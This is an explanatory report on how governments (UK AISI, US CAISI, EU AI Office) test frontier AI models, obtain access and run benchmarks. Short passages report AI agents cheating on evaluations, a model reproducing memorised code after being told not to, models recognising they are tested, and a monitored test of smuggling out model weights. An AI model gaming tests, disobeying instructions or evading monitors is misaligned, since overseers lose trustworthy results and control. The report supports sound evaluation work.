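# Government evaluation of new AI technologies and the advice that follows from it

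## What a government evaluation of AI is and who carries it out

A government evaluation of artificial intelligence is a structured test that a public body runs on an AI system to learn what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards prevent. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute for this work in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare methods. Most of the tests concern dangers that security ministries worried about long before AI, such as attacks on computer networks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud. Some concern the newer worry that an AI system might act outside human control.

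Evaluators usually test a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical parameters, or weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. A chatbot is a model with an interface around it. A model works as an AI agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal with little human help. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer no longer controls its use and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available at the time.

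### Evaluation and its relatives

Evaluation produces evidence. An audit is narrower because it only checks a company or product against an existing rule. Certification formally attests that a product meets such a rule, and buyers or regulators can rely on it. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and enforcement is the action an authority takes when someone breaks the rules.

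In car safety, one agency does several of these jobs. The US road-safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) draws this comparison. The British and American AI institutes run something like the crash tests, but neither can impose a standard. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would fill some of the gaps. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the American institute would license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

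Governments can also take enforcement action without much regard to evaluation. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. The department's own testing centre had apparently examined the technology days earlier, but Transformer judged that the results had little influence on the decision.

### Three questions about a model

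Governments usually want to know first what a model can do. According to *Our Research Agenda*, the UK's AI Security Institute has built more than 80 automated tests of cyber-attack ability, which rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a professional. Automated tests are quick but often fail to show the most a model can do, so cyber and AI specialists also test the model by hand. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

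What a model tends to do is harder to establish than what it can do. The UK institute built one test in which an AI system must smuggle out a model's weights while completing a legitimate task, with a second model watching for the theft. Success shows that the system is able to do this, but doesn't show whether it would try anything similar unprompted. The institute treats that propensity as a separate research question. To study it, testers need situations in which the model has an opportunity to behave badly but nobody asks it to.

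The institute also tested whether models' safeguards hold. It worked with other UK government departments to write requests for technical help with crime, including one on how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting auditors. It reworded these into a larger set and put them to a variety of models, and a language model sorted the answers into substantial help, unsubstantial help and refusals. The institute acknowledges that this work covered only text, tried each request in a single exchange, and measured only compliance.

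These questions are hard to answer with the same version of a model, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Testers of capabilities therefore want a version with reduced safeguards, while testers of safeguards want the version the public will use. The US centre reported in NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards for security testing.

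### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory role, but it gives its findings to ministers and allied governments, influences how AI is tested internationally, and finds problems that developers may then fix. Its research covers cyber-attacks, crime, loss of control over AI systems, the misuse of science, the manipulation of people, and the effects of widespread AI use on society.

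The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would test models from any country, open or closed. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere.

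"Security" here includes protection from harm that models might cause with no malicious person behind it. Kyle's letter also raised this possibility, and concern about it has since grown. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released by 10 Downing Street in December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of AI systems that could build their successors without human control. He had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks.

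### The American centre and its taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under an executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, was that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

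The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Order 14434 of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and agencies such as NASA have been revising older pages to match, including Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so the tests still cover the same technology. The centre is called CAISI below, the name under which it published most of its results.

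Its present duties, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
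- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate methods and tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

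The British renaming narrowed the range of subjects, and the American one also gave the testers a commercial and diplomatic job, which fits awkwardly with independent measurement. The American centre's daily work seems to have changed less than its mission statement. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it still tests frontier models as it did under Biden. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that nobody outside the developer had seen.

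It does this on a small budget. AP reports an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer includes a government loan and puts the total at about $15 million, with the UK institute receiving almost six times that and employing more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

The centre is also vulnerable to political pressure. The administration removed one director in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In November two anonymous former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and funds. The White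 House did not answer AP's specific questions, so it is still unclear how the arrangement works in practice.

CAISI gets expertise that a standards agency lacks through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce that it set up in November 2024 and chairs. As of March 2026, the other members were the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency CISA; the Department of Energy; the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department; the National Security Agency; and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, 2026). They contribute specialists to evaluations and receive the findings for their own work.

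### The EU office and the international network

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the Union's AI law, to general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American bodies, the Office is a supervisor that uses evaluation as one of its tools, and the law binds developers even if they would rather not cooperate.

The national bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The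 national institutes keep their own names, such as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, Canada's Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). The Network's members agree on methods, and in July 2026 they completed a first joint guidance document for evaluators, but the Network has no inspectorate.

### Why a state tests what developers have already tested

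A developer chooses what to test, how hard to test it and how much to publish, and it earns money when the model ships, whereas an outside tester has no stake in the release. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, which suggests that the companies' own testers had missed them. The same documents list none from CAISI, so being a government body is evidently not enough to find what developers miss.

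Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, because their intelligence and defence agencies have seen real attackers at work and have a better idea of which steps those attackers find difficult. UK AISI draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and on defence scientists when it decides which abilities would be dangerous, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The drawback is that some of this work must stay secret, and UK AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods.

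Public accountability, the remaining reason, instead favours publishing results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government published two years of results to give officials, industry and researchers a shared body of evidence and to inform policy. However, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, released with the results, stresses that they were "not intended to make policy recommendations".

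Evaluators can do little of this without the developers' cooperation, at least for models whose weights are private. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

### From the choice of a model to a published result

INESIA advises evaluators with limited time and money to decide first who the result will inform and which result would change the next step. UK AISI works with security agencies to identify how AI could lead to serious harm and which abilities a model would need for that to happen, then builds tests for those abilities.

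The model tested may be an unreleased one that a developer offers or one already in public use. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. Testers can download such a model without asking permission, and US policy calls for evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

The testers then set the model up, give it tools where the task needs them, and adjust prompts and settings until they believe the results reflect its real ability. They run the tests and keep logs, which they need to read because scores can be misleading. For example, CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on evaluations to score higher. Testers also need to compare the model's score with other models' results or with a human baseline, which is the score of people with stated qualifications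 on the same test.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and close to the older GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with much newer models. CAISI also found the gap between the United States and China widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out this disagreement and adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI relies partly on private tests, which prevents developers from training their models on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking those questions.

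Findings about an unreleased model go first to security agencies and to the developer, who may strengthen the safeguards before launch. Only some findings are made public. Canada's institute argues for being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous test questions and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A good published result also includes its uncertainty. The charts in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, show 95% confidence intervals around each model's success rate at turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

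That joint assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, a month after the administration, according to Transformer, stopped CAISI from publishing its model reports. In November, AP still described the reports as halted. NIST has continued to publish guidance on methods. On 24 November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which requests public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

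## How evaluators get access to models, and on what terms

With a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer usually decides which version government testers receive, how long they can use it and what else they may see. Britain and the United States depend on agreements that a developer is free to refuse. The EU has had legal powers to require access, backed by fines, since August 2026.

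### What each kind of access allows

Anyone can test a public product by opening an account. The tester uses the model with the same safeguards as a customer, and can find out whether a criminal would get useful help from it. Refusals make it harder to find the limits of the model's ability. The developer may also change the model or its filters between test runs without telling anyone. Any warning from such testing comes after the public already has the product.

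Testers can download an open-weight model, retrain it and examine its inner workings. A government may therefore be able to study a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed American one whose developer has signed an agreement with that government.

Giving evaluators early access to a model leaves the developer time to fix faults before launch. However, the developer may still be training the model, so the released version can differ from the one the evaluators tested. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities, also takes time, and a few days before launch may not be enough.

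Testers of dangerous abilities need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which developers can provide in two ways. They can switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, which takes little work, or supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. If they only switch off the filters, the model may still refuse, and testers can mistake that for inability. NIST says only that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, so readers of a published score need to know which version produced it. An unreleased model that will help with anything is also dangerous to store, so developers have good reason to ask for strict security in return.

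Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show users only a summary. Evaluators who can read the full text have a better chance of telling whether a model lacked a skill, declined to use it, or recognised that it was being tested. Even the full text can omit things that influenced the answer.

For agents, the record of actions also matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said in an AP story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a tester who only checks that an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way. Testers who run an agent on their own machines can log its actions, but they depend on the developer for the reasoning behind those actions.

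Access to a model's internals means access to its weights, or at least to the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers can use this access to look for signs of evaluation awareness, or to train the model a little further and see whether an ability appears that prompting did not bring out. Developers guard weights more closely than almost anything else, because anyone who copies them has the model.

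The developer's own documents contain information that testing can't reveal, such as what data went into training, what the company's testers found, and which safeguards it plans to have running at launch. A government team can use them to build on the developer's work. But the team has to take the documents partly on trust unless it has enough access to the model to check some of the claims.

### The voluntary agreements

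UK AISI has no power to demand a model. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that these relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*), which is a narrower claim than access to every important model.

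The U.S. AI Safety Institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them. Each company's memorandum of understanding provided for access to its major new models before and after public release. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks.

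On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover testing models before and after release, targeted research and work in classified settings. NIST said they would encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the companies decide how to respond to any findings.

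Meta was not taking part when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was. Seven weeks later, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others did, according to Hale (2026) in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*. Under this system, the government can do little except ask developers to submit their models for testing.

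The government can still ask forcefully. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement while two lawsuits from that dispute were still running. Developers also had investors to consider. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) noted that Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing on 2 June, and that OpenAI was reportedly considering one. A company planning or considering a listing has reasons to cooperate that have little to do with the merits of the tests.

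### Executive Order 14409

The day before the May agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. They linked the idea to Anthropic's Mythos, which could find complicated software flaws and write attacks to exploit them. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June kept the review but made it voluntary. An earlier draft had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), and the final text cut this to 30.

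The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 lays out the process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, of what AI models can do in cyber-attack and defence. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
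2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
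4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The government can get access up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners. Some summaries, including SecureWorld's, describe the window as coming before "wider release", which readers could mistake for the public launch. If a company releases a model to its partners a month before the public, the government could have it up to two months before the public does. Another section of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The early access is therefore meant to help defenders as well as inform officials.

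Section 3 also provides that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can ignore the process without breaking any rule, and can still release a model that qualifies. This protection covers only section 3. The Commerce Department has other powers, including the export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

The order also made CAISI less central. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order has an intelligence agency make the designation, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name him among the people the NSA must consult about a particular model. CAISI's agreements continue alongside the order and also cover biological and chemical risks, which the order leaves out.

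The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), a White House official said that the framework was ready in time and that talks on next steps had begun. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model. Outsiders therefore have an official's word that the system exists, but cannot tell how demanding it is.

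### Should the threshold be secret?

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) opposes keeping the benchmark secret but gives the main reason for doing so, which is that adversaries who read it could work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions, as it does with CAISI's other private tests. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the agencies must maintain the process as well as create it, presumably so that it keeps up with new models. Revising a secret test quietly is easier than amending a published rule.

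Hickok objects mostly to the secrecy of the evaluations. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but their employees without security clearance may not, and neither will many of the people who defend power companies and banks. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records.

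The comparison is only partly fair. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market, so a company it turns down needs a way to challenge the decision, whereas the NSA's designation does not block a release. But the designation does have commercial consequences, because it opens the way for officials to help decide who gets a powerful model first. The order also allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the assessments need not stay entirely secret, though the agencies decide how much to disclose.

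The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to a different weakness in the order. On its reading, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the authority to check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of industry than of the agency they were checking.

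The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which seems easier to justify. An attacker learns almost nothing from a rule about which kinds of hospital or utility qualify for early access, while a company that is turned down has no other way to know why. The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and weaker for the pass mark and the number of models that have reached it, at least once defenders have had time to act.

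The EU publishes its criteria for deciding which general-purpose models face extra duties. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A developer can work out in advance whether the threshold applies. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A secret test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, although the public cannot check the result.

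### Powers to compel

In the EU, the Commission does not need a provider's invitation to evaluate a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider to hand over the documentation the Act already obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

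Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers under Article 101 for refusing to supply documents, supplying misleading ones or denying access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, although at the end of 2026 the power is only months old and there is little record of how the Commission uses it.

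The European procedure begins with paperwork and reaches the model later, whereas CAISI's agreements centre on the model. The European approach suits an authority checking compliance, but it is much less suited to catching a dangerous ability before launch, since the Act does not require a company to wait for an official evaluation before putting a model on the market. Each stage also takes time, and a developer may have replaced the model before the final stage.

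Congress has not given American testers anything comparable. In May 2026 CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, and none of the draft bills to provide one had passed. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan discussion draft from early June that would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, while states such as New York and California were passing their own rules for frontier models. Under the Great American AI Act, described earlier, the compulsory check would be an audit by a licensed private organisation. In October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. That duty is different from having to submit a model for testing.

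The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, UK AISI was still working under voluntary agreements, and some politicians were pressing Prime Minister Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, all in the United States. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

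On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, had not been confirmed until that week, and that the date offered fell in a recess. In a letter to the committee's chair that month, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1 and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had it. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

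On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted time to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

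One reasonable argument for the American position is that a model that can find unknown flaws in software is a risk to every network that hasn't been repaired, and each additional organisation that holds the model could leak it. But the US had described its own review as an offer to developers, and the companies now had to choose between a testing partner and their own government's goodwill. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story.

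On 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The request may have been in force for longer than that, since Mint linked it to Anthropic's decision not to share Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited the reversal to his lobbying, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

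It is still unclear how much access Britain lost. Ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan did not list all the models the institute had received, so Mythos 5.1 may or may not have been among them. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether compulsion would work better

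Under voluntary agreements, companies have given governments unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed, and have agreed to tests in classified settings. A company legally required to provide access might supply only what the law demands and dispute the rest. Voluntary agreements are also quicker to change than laws, which matters when the models change every few months.

The drawback is that companies choose whether to give access, so the most cooperative ones face the most scrutiny. Meta's absence in June is a simple example of the problem, which a law requiring every large developer to submit its models would solve. Such a law would also help with the private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, since the companies can currently limit what those evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what government testing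 is for if developers choose their own outside evaluators. One answer is that a government, unlike a hired evaluator, could be given the right to require access.

Compulsion would have been harder to apply in the autumn dispute. A British law could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. The EU's powers have the same gap, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the European market. A company might also face an order from London or Brussels to share a model and a request from Washington to withhold it, and American companies would probably give more weight to Washington. The US government is best placed to compel early access to closed American models, but Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such requirement.

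## Question sets, benchmarks and comparisons between models

The quickest way for evaluators to learn about a model is to ask it several hundred questions and have a computer score the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so evaluators can also use a benchmark to compare models with each other and with earlier ones. Governments keep private question sets on dangerous subjects such as chemistry and biology, and they run mostly public benchmarks to estimate how far one country's models trail another's.

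### Building a question set

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model can get them right by ruling out the wrong options. UK AISI therefore relies more on open-ended questions, which models typically answer in 100 to 400 words. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) explains how the institute writes the questions and marks the answers.

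Ideally, question writers start from the institute's analysis of how AI could lead to serious harm and take the point of view of the person who might cause it. For example, a question from a novice might contain a common novice misconception. Writers tend to produce exam questions instead, whose difficulty has little to do with the risk. They also have to avoid questions that a simple internet search would answer.

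Each question comes with marking guidance that defines correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. If the guidance requires two items out of five, the question must specify two. The institute usually has people or models try the questions in two or three rounds and rewrites any that are hard to mark. Partial credit shows when a model is getting closer to an ability it doesn't yet have. Evaluators also count the questions a model declined to answer, because a model that attempts half the questions and gets them all right is very different from one that attempts every question and gets half right.

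The evaluators test prompts and tools on one part of the question set and score the model on another, so that their tuning can't inflate the result. They typically collect five answers to each question and average the marks. They aim to estimate what a highly skilled user could get out of the model, so the score is a weaker guide to what an ordinary user would get.

The human baseline depends on who takes the test. Experts with plenty of time and web access give something like an upper limit on human performance, while novices working quickly show what an average user might manage without AI. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend agreeing in advance, with the officials who will use the result, which group a model would have to beat to cause concern. Pay also affects the baseline. When the institute offered a base rate per answer and a bonus for each correct one, some people typed short wrong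 answers to hard questions and moved on. Including such answers would lower the baseline and make the model look better by comparison.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology. Each has more than 280 deliberately difficult, open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the human baseline in biology. They first passed it at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored 60% above it. If those percentages are relative to the baseline, model scores rose from about 23% to about 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

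With 280 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap in biology. Beating the baseline is harder to interpret. In an early round of the institute's tests, the experts had web search and up to an hour to answer the questions, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Someone planning real work could take weeks and ask colleagues. A good written answer also doesn't show that the reader could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Finding that out takes a trial with human participants. On the other hand, the report covers models released up to October 2025, so it probably understates what current models can answer.

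### When the grader is wrong

Experts are too slow and expensive to mark every answer, so UK AISI gives most of the marking to another language model. This grader receives the question, the guidance and the answer, and marks the answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The institute checks the grader against experts using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha is typically between 0.75 and 0.90, so the grader is good but makes mistakes.

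An invented example shows how much the mistakes can matter. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model's true share of right answers is *t*, the share that the grader passes is 0.90*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*). If the grader passes 50% of the answers, then:

*t* = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.43

The model actually answered about 43% of the questions correctly. If human experts had scored 45% with perfect marking, the model would rank above them on its raw score but below them on its corrected score.

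If the grader makes the same errors with every model, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink, so a true difference of ten points would appear as seven. Comparisons become less reliable when the grader treats models differently. If it passed 30% of the wrong answers from a model that writes unusually convincing prose, an observed score of 50% would mean a true score of only 33%. The institute therefore checks for bias towards particular models, or against people, as well as for overall agreement. It had found no evidence that its graders favoured their own answers.

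A grader that works well on a weak model may fail on a stronger one. For a new system that is much more capable or comes from an unfamiliar family, the institute typically has experts mark 50 answers for each question set and compares their marks with the grader's. Because the sample is small, the estimated error rate is imprecise. In the invented example, if 25 of those answers were wrong, the grader's 20% error rate would come from five mistakes, with a standard error of about eight points. Moving the error rate by eight points in either direction puts the model's true score anywhere between 35% and 49%. A model that scores a few points above or below a human baseline has therefore not clearly passed or failed.

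Expert graders make mistakes as well. When several mark the same answers and disagree, either the guidance is unclear or one of them is marking badly.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test items, or material that gives away the answers, appeared in a model's training data. A contaminated test measures memory along with ability, and it usually makes a model look better than it is.

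Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't solve this. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In some runs it gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. This was allowed, but in separate tests the researchers told the model not to reproduce memorised code, and it repeatedly did. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have mistaken the model's memory for skill at finding flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code.

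Secrecy keeps questions out of training data and guards against deliberate manipulation. techUK (2024), a British trade association, gave the risk of manipulation as the reason the UK institute would not publish its detailed results and methods. Questions in chemistry and biology pose a further problem, because a good one may itself help someone do harm.

NIST has tested face recognition software on secret data since the early 2000s. Companies send NIST working copies of their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers against photographs that the companies don't have. It then publishes how often each algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it misses a true match. Nobody can tune a product to the photographs, so NIST can reuse them. NIST's AITE programme, which dates from July 2026, now also tests on data that developers have not seen.

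Test questions are harder to keep secret with closed language models, because the developer keeps the model and evaluators must send the questions to its servers. Each test therefore risks exposing questions that evaluators want to use again. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its reasoning benchmarks "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. With open-weight models, evaluators can keep the questions to themselves. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on cloud servers that it controls, so its secret tests are safer to use on Chinese models than on American ones.

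Governments also need a supply of new questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. The government chose the subject. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Each question is a realistic request that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company had held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale also works for private clients, so the value of DualChem depends partly on how well the company guards it.

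### Agreeing on how to run a benchmark

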